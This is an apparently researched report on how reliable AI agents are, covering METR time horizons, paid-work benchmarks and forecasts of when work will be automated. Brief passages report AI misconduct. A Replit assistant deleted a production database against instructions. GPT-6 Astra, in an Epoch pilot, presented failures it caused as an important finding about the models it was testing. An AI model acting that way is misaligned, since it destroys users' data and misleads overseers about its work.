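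The test assumes that runs of the same task are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, that METR's curve has the right shape, and that nobody chose which tasks to rerun based on their results. The conclusion that risk rises within a task also assumes that the first two hours of an eight-hour task resemble a two-hour task. METR's data can't be used to test this, because each task appears at only one length. Long tasks could instead be harder for AI from start to finish. Zhao's result removes the main reason for believing that the risk falls, but it is much weaker evidence that the risk rises.

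In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in four domains by adding steps, and collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5 and Claude models. Bad plans and forgotten instructions accounted for more of the failures as tasks grew longer. This is consistent with a rising risk of failure, but some of the extra steps also made the tasks more complicated, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of length.

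### When does trying again help?

Repeated runs of the same task usually end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if METR's fitted curves were right and runs were independent, about 60% of sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. An agent that has just failed a task will therefore probably fail it again, so retrying helps less than the agent's average success rate suggests. But an agent that has succeeded at a task several times will probably succeed again, so employers can find out by trial which tasks are safe to delegate, provided the same tasks keep coming up.

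Merlet Echavarría's preprint *The reliability gap* (2026) measures the same effect in time horizons. According to Zhao, it finds that requiring four runs to all succeed shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3. If runs were independent and β were 0.8, the factor would be eight. The requirement therefore sets the horizon back by little more than one doubling, instead of three. This is still a modest standard, because the agent has to produce the four successes only half the time.

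Retrying can also do harm, because an agent restarted from a saved state may repeat actions it has already taken in the outside world, including payments. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

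A second reader checking the record might have helped more. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains no successful runs, so it gives no estimate of how many false alarms such a reader would raise. It does suggest that many failures are easier to detect than to avoid, and an unreliable agent is useful when that is true.

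### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss reanalyzes METR's data in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* and argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 15 minutes and Moss estimated 48 seconds.

The argument concerns tasks that take people the same time but differ in difficulty for an AI. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length. An easier task can raise that chance by at most 20 percentage points, but a harder one can lower it by up to 80. The agent's success rate on a randomly chosen task of that length is therefore below 80%. An employer who doesn't know which tasks are hard needs the success rate for a random task.

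People who work with METR accepted the distinction but disputed the size of the correction. METR fits its curve to all tasks at each length, including the hard ones, so the curve's slope already reflects much of the variation in difficulty. Moss conceded that METR's figure doesn't describe a task of average difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model whose 80% horizons were about twice METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had treated errors in the guessed task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

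Barry's note for METR also points towards longer 80% horizons. Careless failures on very easy tasks shorten the 80% horizon, even though they lengthen the 50% one, and other reasonable curves make the 80% horizon up to twice as long. The tenfold cut is therefore probably too large. But statisticians using much the same data have estimated 80% horizons from a tenth of METR's figure to double it, so it would be a mistake to plan around the published number as if it were a measurement.

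### Is reliability improving as fast as average success?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton directly measured the reliability of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files, and from 26 customer-service cases in which agents change bookings or issue refunds. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

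Average success climbed steadily over the two years, but the group's overall reliability score rose only a little, improving moderately in customer service and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they got no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. An agent that could reliably flag its own failures would provide the cheap check that the worked example depends on.

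The slow rise in the score is easy to misread, because the consistency measure is meant to be independent of ability and so doesn't show how much work an employer can depend on an agent to do. For each task, the group calculates the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent therefore gets a perfect 1 on a task it always fails, just as it does on one it always completes. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the agent with the lowest average success (17%) scores 0.80 for consistency, while the top-ranked agent, which succeeds 75% of the time, scores 0.83.

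We can recover something closer to that from the same two columns. If A is average success and C is consistency, the average of p² is (C − 1 + 4A)/4. After a small correction for having only five runs, this gives the chance that two attempts at a task both succeed. That chance is about 10% for the weakest agent and 69% for the top-ranked one, in both cases only about 6 points below the rate for a single attempt. The top-ranked agent therefore leads by about as much on repeatable success as on average success. This calculation assumes that the tracker averages both columns over the benchmarks in the same way, and it covers only repeated attempts at an identically worded task.

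Princeton has also corrected its consistency formula, which originally gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results. Figures from the first version of the paper therefore understate agents' consistency.

### Different jobs, different thresholds

A programmer who reviews an agent's code before using it can tolerate many failures. An agent that answers customers directly has less room for error, because its refunds and cancellations take effect at once. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant yet unacceptable when working unsupervised. Aviation has a much stricter standard. US regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a rate that no test on a few hundred tasks could verify.

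The average success rate is also a poor guide when a few mistakes are far worse than the rest. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this as common for agents, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. Suppose an agent completes 99.9% of its tasks but destroys $5 million worth of data once in every 10,000. Those losses average $500 per task, more than many tasks are worth. An assistant from the software company Replit has already deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Limiting what an agent can delete or spend may make it usable sooner than raising its success rate from 99.9% to 99.95%.

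Employers accept mistakes from people, so they could instead require an agent to be as reliable as the worker it replaces. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest tasks on which agents are at least as reliable as METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Matching the worker is the right standard for deciding whether to replace them, but METR's testers were new to the projects. Experienced employees would probably fail less often, so it would take longer for agents to become as reliable as them.

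### Is high reliability only a matter of time?

If the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, both double at the same rate. The 80% horizon then reaches any given length a fixed time after the 50% horizon does. METR's original data fitted this well, with doubling times of 213 and 212 days. The same reasoning applies to the 99% horizon, but its fraction comes from a curve and nobody has measured it.

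On the three curves in the earlier table, the 99% horizon is 69, 312 or about 1,160 times shorter than the 50% horizon. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach a given length 22, 30 or 37 months after the 50% horizon does. With a doubling time of seven months, the lag would be 43, 58 or 71 months. The curves disagree widely about today's 99% horizon, but this changes the lag by only 15 months at the current pace, and the pace matters more. Moss's correction postpones a one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months if growth is exponential and by 11 months on the quadratic curve.

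The fraction may not be constant, however. METR's 50% horizon was about 4 times its 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5.5 times for GPT-5, around 7 times for Claude Opus 4.5 and roughly 10 times for Claude Opus 4.6. If this continued, the 80% horizon would fall further behind the 50% horizon. But these ratios depend on the steepness that METR estimates separately for each model, and Barry found that using a single steepness for all models predicts new results better. Hamilton likewise found no link between κ and a model's size. The widening is therefore more likely to come from noisy fits than from a real change in the agents.

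A minimum failure rate would be a more serious obstacle. Barry tried a version of METR's curve in which agents fail at least one task in 200, however short the tasks are, and this version predicted results about as well as the original. If agents do have a minimum failure rate that high, they can't reach 99.9% reliability on even the shortest tasks, and longer time horizons won't help unless newer models also make fewer careless mistakes.

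## How well do agents do on tasks taken from paid work?

Professionals now often prefer the best agents' reports, spreadsheets and slides to those made by another professional, but agents still fail most freelance design projects and most assignments in banking, consulting and law. These results come from tests in which researchers collect jobs that people do for money, give the agent the files a worker would have, and judge its work by the standards of the trade. Few of these jobs can be checked automatically, so grading is slow and open to dispute.

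### How the suites are built

The best-known benchmark of this kind is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025). It covers 44 occupations with large total wages and mostly digital work, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals from those occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a customer's quote from a price list, following World Health Organization standards. Other members of the occupation compare the agent's work with a professional's without being told which is which. The score is the share of tasks on which they rate the agent's work as good or better. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks and bases its scores on those.

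For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork for an average of $41 each, including the brief, the input files and the final product. The 240 projects in the test suite had originally cost $633 on average. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations showing their features, based on photographs. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if most of them think its work fulfils the brief as well as the freelancer's and would be accepted by a reasonable client. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds.

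For *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote 480 tasks set in 33 simulated workplaces. An agent might have to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using a file system that also holds documents about an unrelated client. An AI model checks the result against a list of criteria. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) describes grading in which the agent passes only if the result meets every criterion.

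Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare the three suites for Epoch AI. These are the main differences, with the best scores at launch and the most recent ones:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them | Mostly finished freelance jobs | Professionals wrote them and made them hard for AI |
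| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs | Written answers |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant ones too |
| Grader | Professionals | Trained evaluators | AI model with a list of criteria |
| Left out | Conversations, company software, unwritten know-how | Talking to clients, teamwork, back-end programming | Web research, all other occupations |
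| Launch score | 47.6% | 2.5% | 24% |
| Later score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 30% (February 2026) |

### Scores since launch

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score when GDPval came out. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Graders therefore preferred the AI's work more than twice as often as the professional's. Several generations of models have come out since, and they probably score higher.

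When the Remote Labor Index launched, the best performer was the commercial agent Manus, which completed about six of the 240 projects. These were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 in total out of a possible $143,991. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the July 2026 results: 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes 16.1% for Fable 5.

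Part of the rise may come from giving agents more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham report that agents in the first tests had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. In July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would. But the researchers had already extended the time limit and installed more software by the time Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, so better models probably account for much of the increase. The July results predate models that are better at operating software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

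At a 15.8% success rate, a client who tries an agent first could still lose money. If the successes were projects of average price, a 15.8% chance of saving $633 would be worth $100. For a project at the median price of $200, the chance is worth only $32. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, and the client would also have to check the result.

Agents also have a lot of room to improve on newer suites. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reports that AI models scored below 25% on tasks that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, drew from more than 50 industries. In November 2026 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first. Kan and colleagues think it was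 a mistake to choose GDPval's occupations by their share of the economy, because many ordinary tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Leaving those tasks out makes sense for tracking where the best models will be used first, but not for forecasting the effect on the whole economy.

### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagreed

In autumn 2025, one could cite GDPval to argue that AI had nearly caught up with professionals, or the Remote Labor Index to argue that it could do almost none of the work people pay for. The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, since both research groups tested GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

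The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are longer than GDPval's tasks, but this explains only part of the gap in scores. Half of the projects took people more than 11.5 hours, while *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for GDPval's public tasks. The projects are four to five times as long, whether we compare medians or averages. If success fell with length as it does on METR's curve, with a β of 0.8, an agent that scored 47.6% on GDPval would score 20 to 23% on the Remote Labor Index, whereas the best agent scored 2.5%.

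Differences in supplied context explain even less, because both suites give the agent everything it needs. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval tasks when the request contained less context, so both suites probably overstate how well agents would do in a job where the worker has to find out what the boss wants.

File formats seem to matter most. GDPval tasks mainly require office documents, whereas most freelance projects require visual or audio work. The few projects that agents completed at launch were mainly audio editing, image generation, report writing, data collection and code for interactive charts. Of the failed submissions, evaluators found that 46% were of poor quality, 36% had missing or incomplete parts and 18% had corrupted files. Some had several of these faults. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. In another project,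 a house changed appearance from one 3D view to the next. A person would notice such mistakes by opening the file, but the agents were bad at checking visual work.

The grading also differs. GDPval's graders choose the better of two pieces of work, while the Remote Labor Index's graders judge whether a client would accept the work. A report can be better than a colleague's overall but unusable because of one error, or it can lose because of its layout and still be usable. On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 was particularly good at formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was particularly accurate. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to render its files as images and check them, graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. Presentation influenced the graders, though a real client would care about it too. Someone would have to grade the same work both ways to find out how much of the gap comes from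 the grading.

The two results were compatible because agents were good at producing office documents from complete instructions and bad at making multimedia products. Neither score was an estimate of how much of the economy AI could automate.

### High partial scores, no finished tasks

Epoch AI's staff have tested agents on tasks from their own jobs. The tests began in February 2026, when one researcher tried to hand over his work and the agents failed every task (Epoch AI, *How close is AI to taking my job?*). By October the staff had assembled 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They grade the results by hand against a list of what they expect from an employee. A score of 100% means they would be happy to automate the task.

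*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with an average score of 65%. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre, which is a lower standard.

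An agent that scores 65% may have met only the easier requirements, so it isn't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. For example, agents could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fixing a mistake like that requires running the experiment again as well as editing the write-up.

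Other failures came from poor taste. Given many examples of Epoch AI's house style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart with too much information, whereas the human designer had made a simple one. Hong found that models doing research reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. Agents did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, which fits the earlier evidence that they do worse when a task depends on judgement.

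An agent can earn high partial scores while finishing few or no tasks. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one. At 65% per requirement, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 82% it does so 14% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. Real requirements vary in difficulty, and a few hard ones can keep an agent from finishing tasks for much longer. But the number of finished tasks can easily stay near zero during years of real improvement and then climb quickly. The same is true of APEX-Agents, where missing a single criterion counts as a failure.

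The finding that no model met the standard on any task is also weaker evidence against agents than it appears. Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If staff remove each task once agents master it, the remaining set will always contain almost no mastered tasks.

### What paid work adds to time horizons

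These suites provide a check on METR's time horizons using work that METR didn't choose, and Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse on them than its horizon predicts. METR put that horizon at about 12 hours. If it applied to freelance work, Opus 4.6 should complete about half of the Remote Labor Index projects of median length, but it completed only 4% of the whole suite. APEX-Agents tasks take people about two hours. A 12-hour horizon with a β of 0.8 predicts 81% success on tasks of that length, and Opus 4.6 achieved 30%. Some of the gap on APEX-Agents is due to the suite's design, because its makers revised tasks to make them harder for AI and a pass requires meeting every criterion.

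The Center for AI Safety also tested whether agents do worse on freelance projects that take people longer. For each of the three models in its July results, the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the human working time increased. Agents can't yet transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

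This is a serious problem for applying a single time horizon to all remote work. If success doesn't fall with length, neither the fitted curve's 50% point nor a doubling time calculated from it is meaningful. The software trend isn't undermined, because length does predict difficulty there. Length might affect success within one type of freelance work, such as video editing, but mixing the types could hide the effect. With only 240 projects in 23 categories, there are too few to show it clearly.

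### How far to trust the scores

In all three suites, a task ends when the agent hands in its work. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, distinguish work that is finished on delivery from responsibilities that stay open while other people respond and circumstances change. Most jobs contain both, as when an accountant delivers a spreadsheet but also has to keep a company's books in order. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* makes a similar point about GDPval, which measures tasks, whereas a job such as a professor's combines teaching, research, writing and supporting students. Brand and Burnham expect that even perfect scores would change such jobs without ending them, as coding agents have done for programmers, and that people would spend more time delegating and checking. That seems right for these suites, but it is weak evidence about what a later agent could do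 if it also took on open responsibilities.

The graders are another source of doubt. On GDPval, two human experts agree 71% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement on the Remote Labor Index, but evaluators rejected almost every project, and two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as agents' work gets more complex. A perfect score is also unrealistic, because a second freelancer would sometimes fall short of the first, just as open-source maintainers rejected some changes written by people.

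Automated grading is much cheaper, but it can badly misjudge new models. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens and inspects the files, and tuned it to match the human acceptance rate on earlier models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, where people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.3%. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, alongside a crude, malformed 3D model. A judge that can't operate the 3D software won't catch this. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help to compare models but not to estimate how much work they can do. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. The problem is probably smaller on APEX-Agents, where the judge mostly checks specific facts.

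GDPval may soon be too easy to distinguish the best models. It is also going out of date, because over half of its tasks depend on web research. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% are set at a date that has now passed, so an agent asked to predict the energy market in early 2025 can look up what happened. *Joules-to-GDP* adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations, with a median length of four hours and six reference files instead of one. Harder tasks make it possible to tell strong models apart again, but scores on them can't be added directly to the old trend line. Researchers would also have to run older models on the new tasks, which is expensive when experts spend over an hour on each comparison.

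## What do those task suites say about when work will be automated?

Current trends suggest that by about 2030 AI could produce usable work on most text-based tasks, if someone gives it each task separately with all the information it needs. Automating work would take longer, because employers would still have to combine the tasks, check the results and reorganise around AI. Estimates of how long that would take range from a few years to several decades.

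### Turning scores into dates

To estimate from a task suite when work will be automated, a forecaster plots the best scores against the models' release dates, fits a curve and finds when it reaches some high score. Weighting the tasks by wages or working hours turns the score into a share of the economy's work.

*GDPval models could automate the U.S. economy by 2027*, a LessWrong post published soon after OpenAI released its GDPval suite, fitted a straight line to the log-odds of just three models' scores. The line implied that experts would prefer the AI's work to a professional's 75% of the time by mid-2026 and 95% by late 2027. The post therefore concluded that AI could automate most of current US GDP as early as 2027.

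The curve predicted scores well at first. GPT-5.2 Pro had already reached 74% on GDPval, counting ties, by February 2026. But the conclusion is less well supported, because even a perfect score would leave out much of the economy, and a grader's preference for an agent's spreadsheet doesn't show that a company could do without the person who used to make it. Epoch AI pointed out that month that models had matched experts on GDPval while the economic effects of AI remained muted.

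The answer depends far more on what counts as delegable than on the weights. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) estimates that people could delegate 35.2% of the world's working time to AI agents, or 37.7% without accounting for how many people do each kind of job. But they could fully delegate only 2.5%. Weights also go out of date, because once an agent takes over a task, the tasks it can't do fill more of the working day.

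Usage figures don't solve the problem either. Anthropic classified 77% of a sample of its business customers' conversations with Claude as automation, but *Burning the Bridge* (2026) notes that this counts conversations among selected users. It doesn't measure the share of a country's work that people have handed over to AI.

### A survey of thousands of tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It asked workers to judge AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The study started with the US Department of Labor's catalogue of 18,786 work tasks and kept the 63% for which GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of these tasks. Each example went to five models, drawn from 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, with answers limited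 to 700 words.

The raters had at least six months' experience in the occupation, and nobody told them that AI had written the answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. A 7 means the answer is just good enough for the manager to use without edits. An 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. The July 2026 version of the study draws on 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks.

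Success at the lowest of these standards ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in maintenance and repair, where the study covers only the written part of the job. For the best models available at the time, success on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues extended that trend to 2030:

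| Required quality, without edits | Success across all 41 models | Projected success of the best models by 2030 | Time for the failure rate to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just sufficient | 60% | 88 to 97% | 2.2 to 2.8 years |
| Average worker | 50% | 85 to 96% | 2.3 to 3.1 years |
| Better than average | 27% | 78 to 91% | 3.2 to 4.5 years |

The ranges cover tasks of different lengths. An earlier version, which ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) covered in April, projected 80 to 95% success by 2029 at the lowest standard, so the extra data didn't change the projection much. Near-perfect success at average-worker quality would take until about 2035.

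Mertens and colleagues call these projections an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. Progress could still exceed them, however, because the newest model in the survey came out in August 2025 and time horizons kept growing fast after that.

The survey also tests something easier than a job, because each model gave one written answer and never had to open a file, use software or consult a colleague. So the projections describe how often AI will produce a usable answer to a well-described problem.

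### Waves, tides and warning time

The study's title contrasts two ways automation could arrive. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length. In a rising tide, it improves gradually at tasks of every length. Which one happens depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In the survey, the success rate hardly falls as tasks get longer. It is only about 6.6 percentage points lower for a task ten times as long, which lowers the odds of success by a factor of about 1.3. When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data, a tenfold increase in length lowered the odds by a factor of 2.9. In about half of the survey's job families, they found no clear relationship between length and success.

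A flat curve makes doubling times misleading. In the survey, the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's latest figure. But one doubling raises success on a given task from 50% to only 52%, compared with 64% on METR's curve if β is 0.8. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate.

People would get much less warning on METR's curve than on the survey's trend. On METR's curve, the success rate at tasks of a given length rises from 20% to 80% in five doublings, or 18 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. On the survey's trend, the same rise takes nearly eight years.

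The survey's design may partly explain why success changed little with task length. A tenth of its examples would supposedly take a person 25 hours or more, yet the models answered them in 700 words or fewer. Someone writing a report for 25 hours probably spends most of that time finding things out, and the survey's examples supply those facts at the start. But short answers can't be the whole explanation, because the Remote Labor Index also found no fall in success with length, and its agents had to deliver finished products.

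A gradual rise in the average can also hide sudden changes in particular tasks. Agents tend to succeed every time at some tasks and fail every time at others. If each task switches from failure to success at a different date, the average rises smoothly, but the people who do each task get little notice. The survey can't detect this, because each model answered each example only once.

A gradual rise in success also doesn't guarantee gradual adoption. If employers wait until AI reaches, say, 90% success, and success rates differ little between short and long tasks, then tasks of very different lengths will reach that threshold at around the same time. On the survey's trend, six-minute tasks and five-day tasks would reach it within three years of each other. A government tracking average success rates would have warning, but it might then have to deal with automation in many occupations at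 once.

### A job made of ten linked tasks

The raters judged every task separately, but in most jobs the result of one task feeds into the next. For example, a job might consist of ten linked tasks that each take a worker an hour. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of getting each task right and nobody repairs its mistakes, it gets the whole job right about 60% of the time (0.95^10).

If the agent can do only nine of the ten tasks, the worker still needs an hour for the tenth. Each worker can then finish at most ten times as many jobs as before, however fast the agent becomes.

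Reviewing the agent's work changes both results. In the table, a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each of the agent's tasks, catches four out of five mistakes before they affect the next task, and takes an hour to redo each faulty task. The agent's time is negligible, and the worker makes no mistakes.

| Arrangement | Whole job comes out right | Human time per job |
|---|---|---|
| Worker does all ten tasks | 100% | 10 hours |
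| Agent does all ten, no review | 60% | None |
| Agent does all ten, with review | 90% | 2 hours 54 minutes |
| Agent does nine, no review | 63% | 1 hour |
| Agent does nine, with review | 91% | 3 hours 37 minutes |

Reviewing the agent's work makes it far more dependable, but reduces the gain from automating nine tasks from tenfold to less than threefold. Speeding up the review would then help more than speeding up the agent.

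More than 60% of unreviewed jobs will be done correctly if mistakes cluster in a few awkward jobs. If mistakes are independent, as in the example, an agent working without review at the success rates the survey projects for 2030 would complete between 28% and 74% of ten-task jobs.

### Why the gap could be long

The best-known case for a long gap is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to take decades to transform the economy. In their view, better models have to become useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change, and there is a limit to how fast each of these can happen.

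In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says the last stage has barely begun, and he compares it to the electrification of factories. Factory owners first put electric generators where their steam engines had been, which didn't work well. They took 40 years to work out that electricity let them put power wherever they needed it and rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line.

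Narayanan's modern example is software, where writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of the work to begin with. If agents did that third instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would get only 1.5 times as much done. They would still have to find out what customers want and understand the code well enough to answer for it. Liability keeps people involved even when an agent's work is good.

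The task suites also leave out much of what a worker knows. Brand and Burnham note that the suites isolate tasks from a company's policies, processes and strategy. Giving an agent that context and connecting it to a company's systems both cost money, and small firms may not find it worthwhile.

Jobs also change as agents take over parts of them. In February 2026 an Epoch AI researcher gave even odds that AI would be able to write one of his articles, with two rounds of comments, by around the start of 2029. He expected to keep his job for several years after that. If AI learned to prepare good podcast questions, for instance, the hard part would become asking follow-ups during the conversation. Such bottlenecks are hard to foresee, so he thinks forecasts based on listing a job's tasks and estimating when AI will be able to do each one will usually be too early.

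Employment figures are weaker evidence for a long gap. Narayanan notes that AI came close to human translators nearly a decade ago, yet the number of translators has stayed roughly stable. But machines could be doing most of the world's translation while cheaper translation creates enough demand to keep the same number of people busy. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) use the example of programming to argue that there is no threshold of ability beyond which AI replaces workers en masse. The example is good evidence about the agents of mid-2026, but it can't rule out a threshold that agents haven't reached.

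### Why it could be short

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can. If a task still needs a person, a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. The same goes for managing other AIs. In the ten-task job, the tenth task would hold up the other nine only until somebody collected the data.

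This is a good answer to the claim that some tasks will always need people, but it doesn't give a date. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about timing, and nobody can record a task before discovering that it is the bottleneck. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields. Its main objection is that their essay understates AI's impact.

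Cost should matter less over time. *Burning the Bridge* cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5's score on a standard exam fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in under two years. The cost of having an agent do a whole job may fall more slowly, because agents process far more text than chatbots do.

The tasks left to people may also hold back the economy less than the ten-task job suggests. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* uses data from the pandemic's shift to remote work to argue that work people can't do remotely is unlikely to become a major bottleneck, even after AI automates all remote work. Customers and companies can often switch to products that need less of the scarce work, but a worker with a fixed list of ten tasks can't make that kind of switch.

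The disagreement is about who does the reorganising. Capable agents might help redesign a company, which electricity couldn't do for a factory, and a new firm could build its work around them from the start. Electricity's 40-year precedent is therefore probably too pessimistic for digital work with few legal restrictions. It is a better guide to medicine, law and other fields where regulators, courts and customers have to accept the change.

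Narayanan and Kapoor also say that a breakthrough in AI's abilities shouldn't change anyone's mind about their thesis, since they expect AI's effects to be slow even if progress stays fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point instead to how people use AI, noting that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. If they are right, even a perfect score on every task suite would be little help in predicting when the economy will change. However, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

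## How often do agents succeed at the work people actually give them?

In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These were jobs that researchers wanted done rather than invented tests, which makes the figures unusually relevant to forecasts about automating AI research. But the researchers chose what to delegate, and their choices changed during the year.

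### How OpenAI counts a success

The figures come from two 2026 OpenAI reports that share the main title *Research acceleration*. The first appeared in September and covers January to July. The second, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, appeared in November and uses an updated method.

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and plotted only points based on at least 50 sessions and 50 users.

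Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The hours are estimates of human working time, although Fortune (2026) describes them as the time the agents took.

The November figures count only successes without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives them for two lengths of task:

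| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the remaining tasks succeeded after a researcher stepped in. If over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved an intervention in October, agents with some human help would have succeeded at more than 70% of tasks of that length. The true figure is probably lower, because agents have been getting more independent and the method has changed. The success rate with help is the right measure of whether agents are useful, but judging whether they can replace the researcher requires the rate without help.

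Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could bias the results in either direction. If the classifier couldn't decide about 30% of tasks, a 46% success rate on the rest would be consistent with an overall rate anywhere from 32% to 62%. But tasks with clear outcomes tend to be cleaner, so the published rates are more likely too high than too low.

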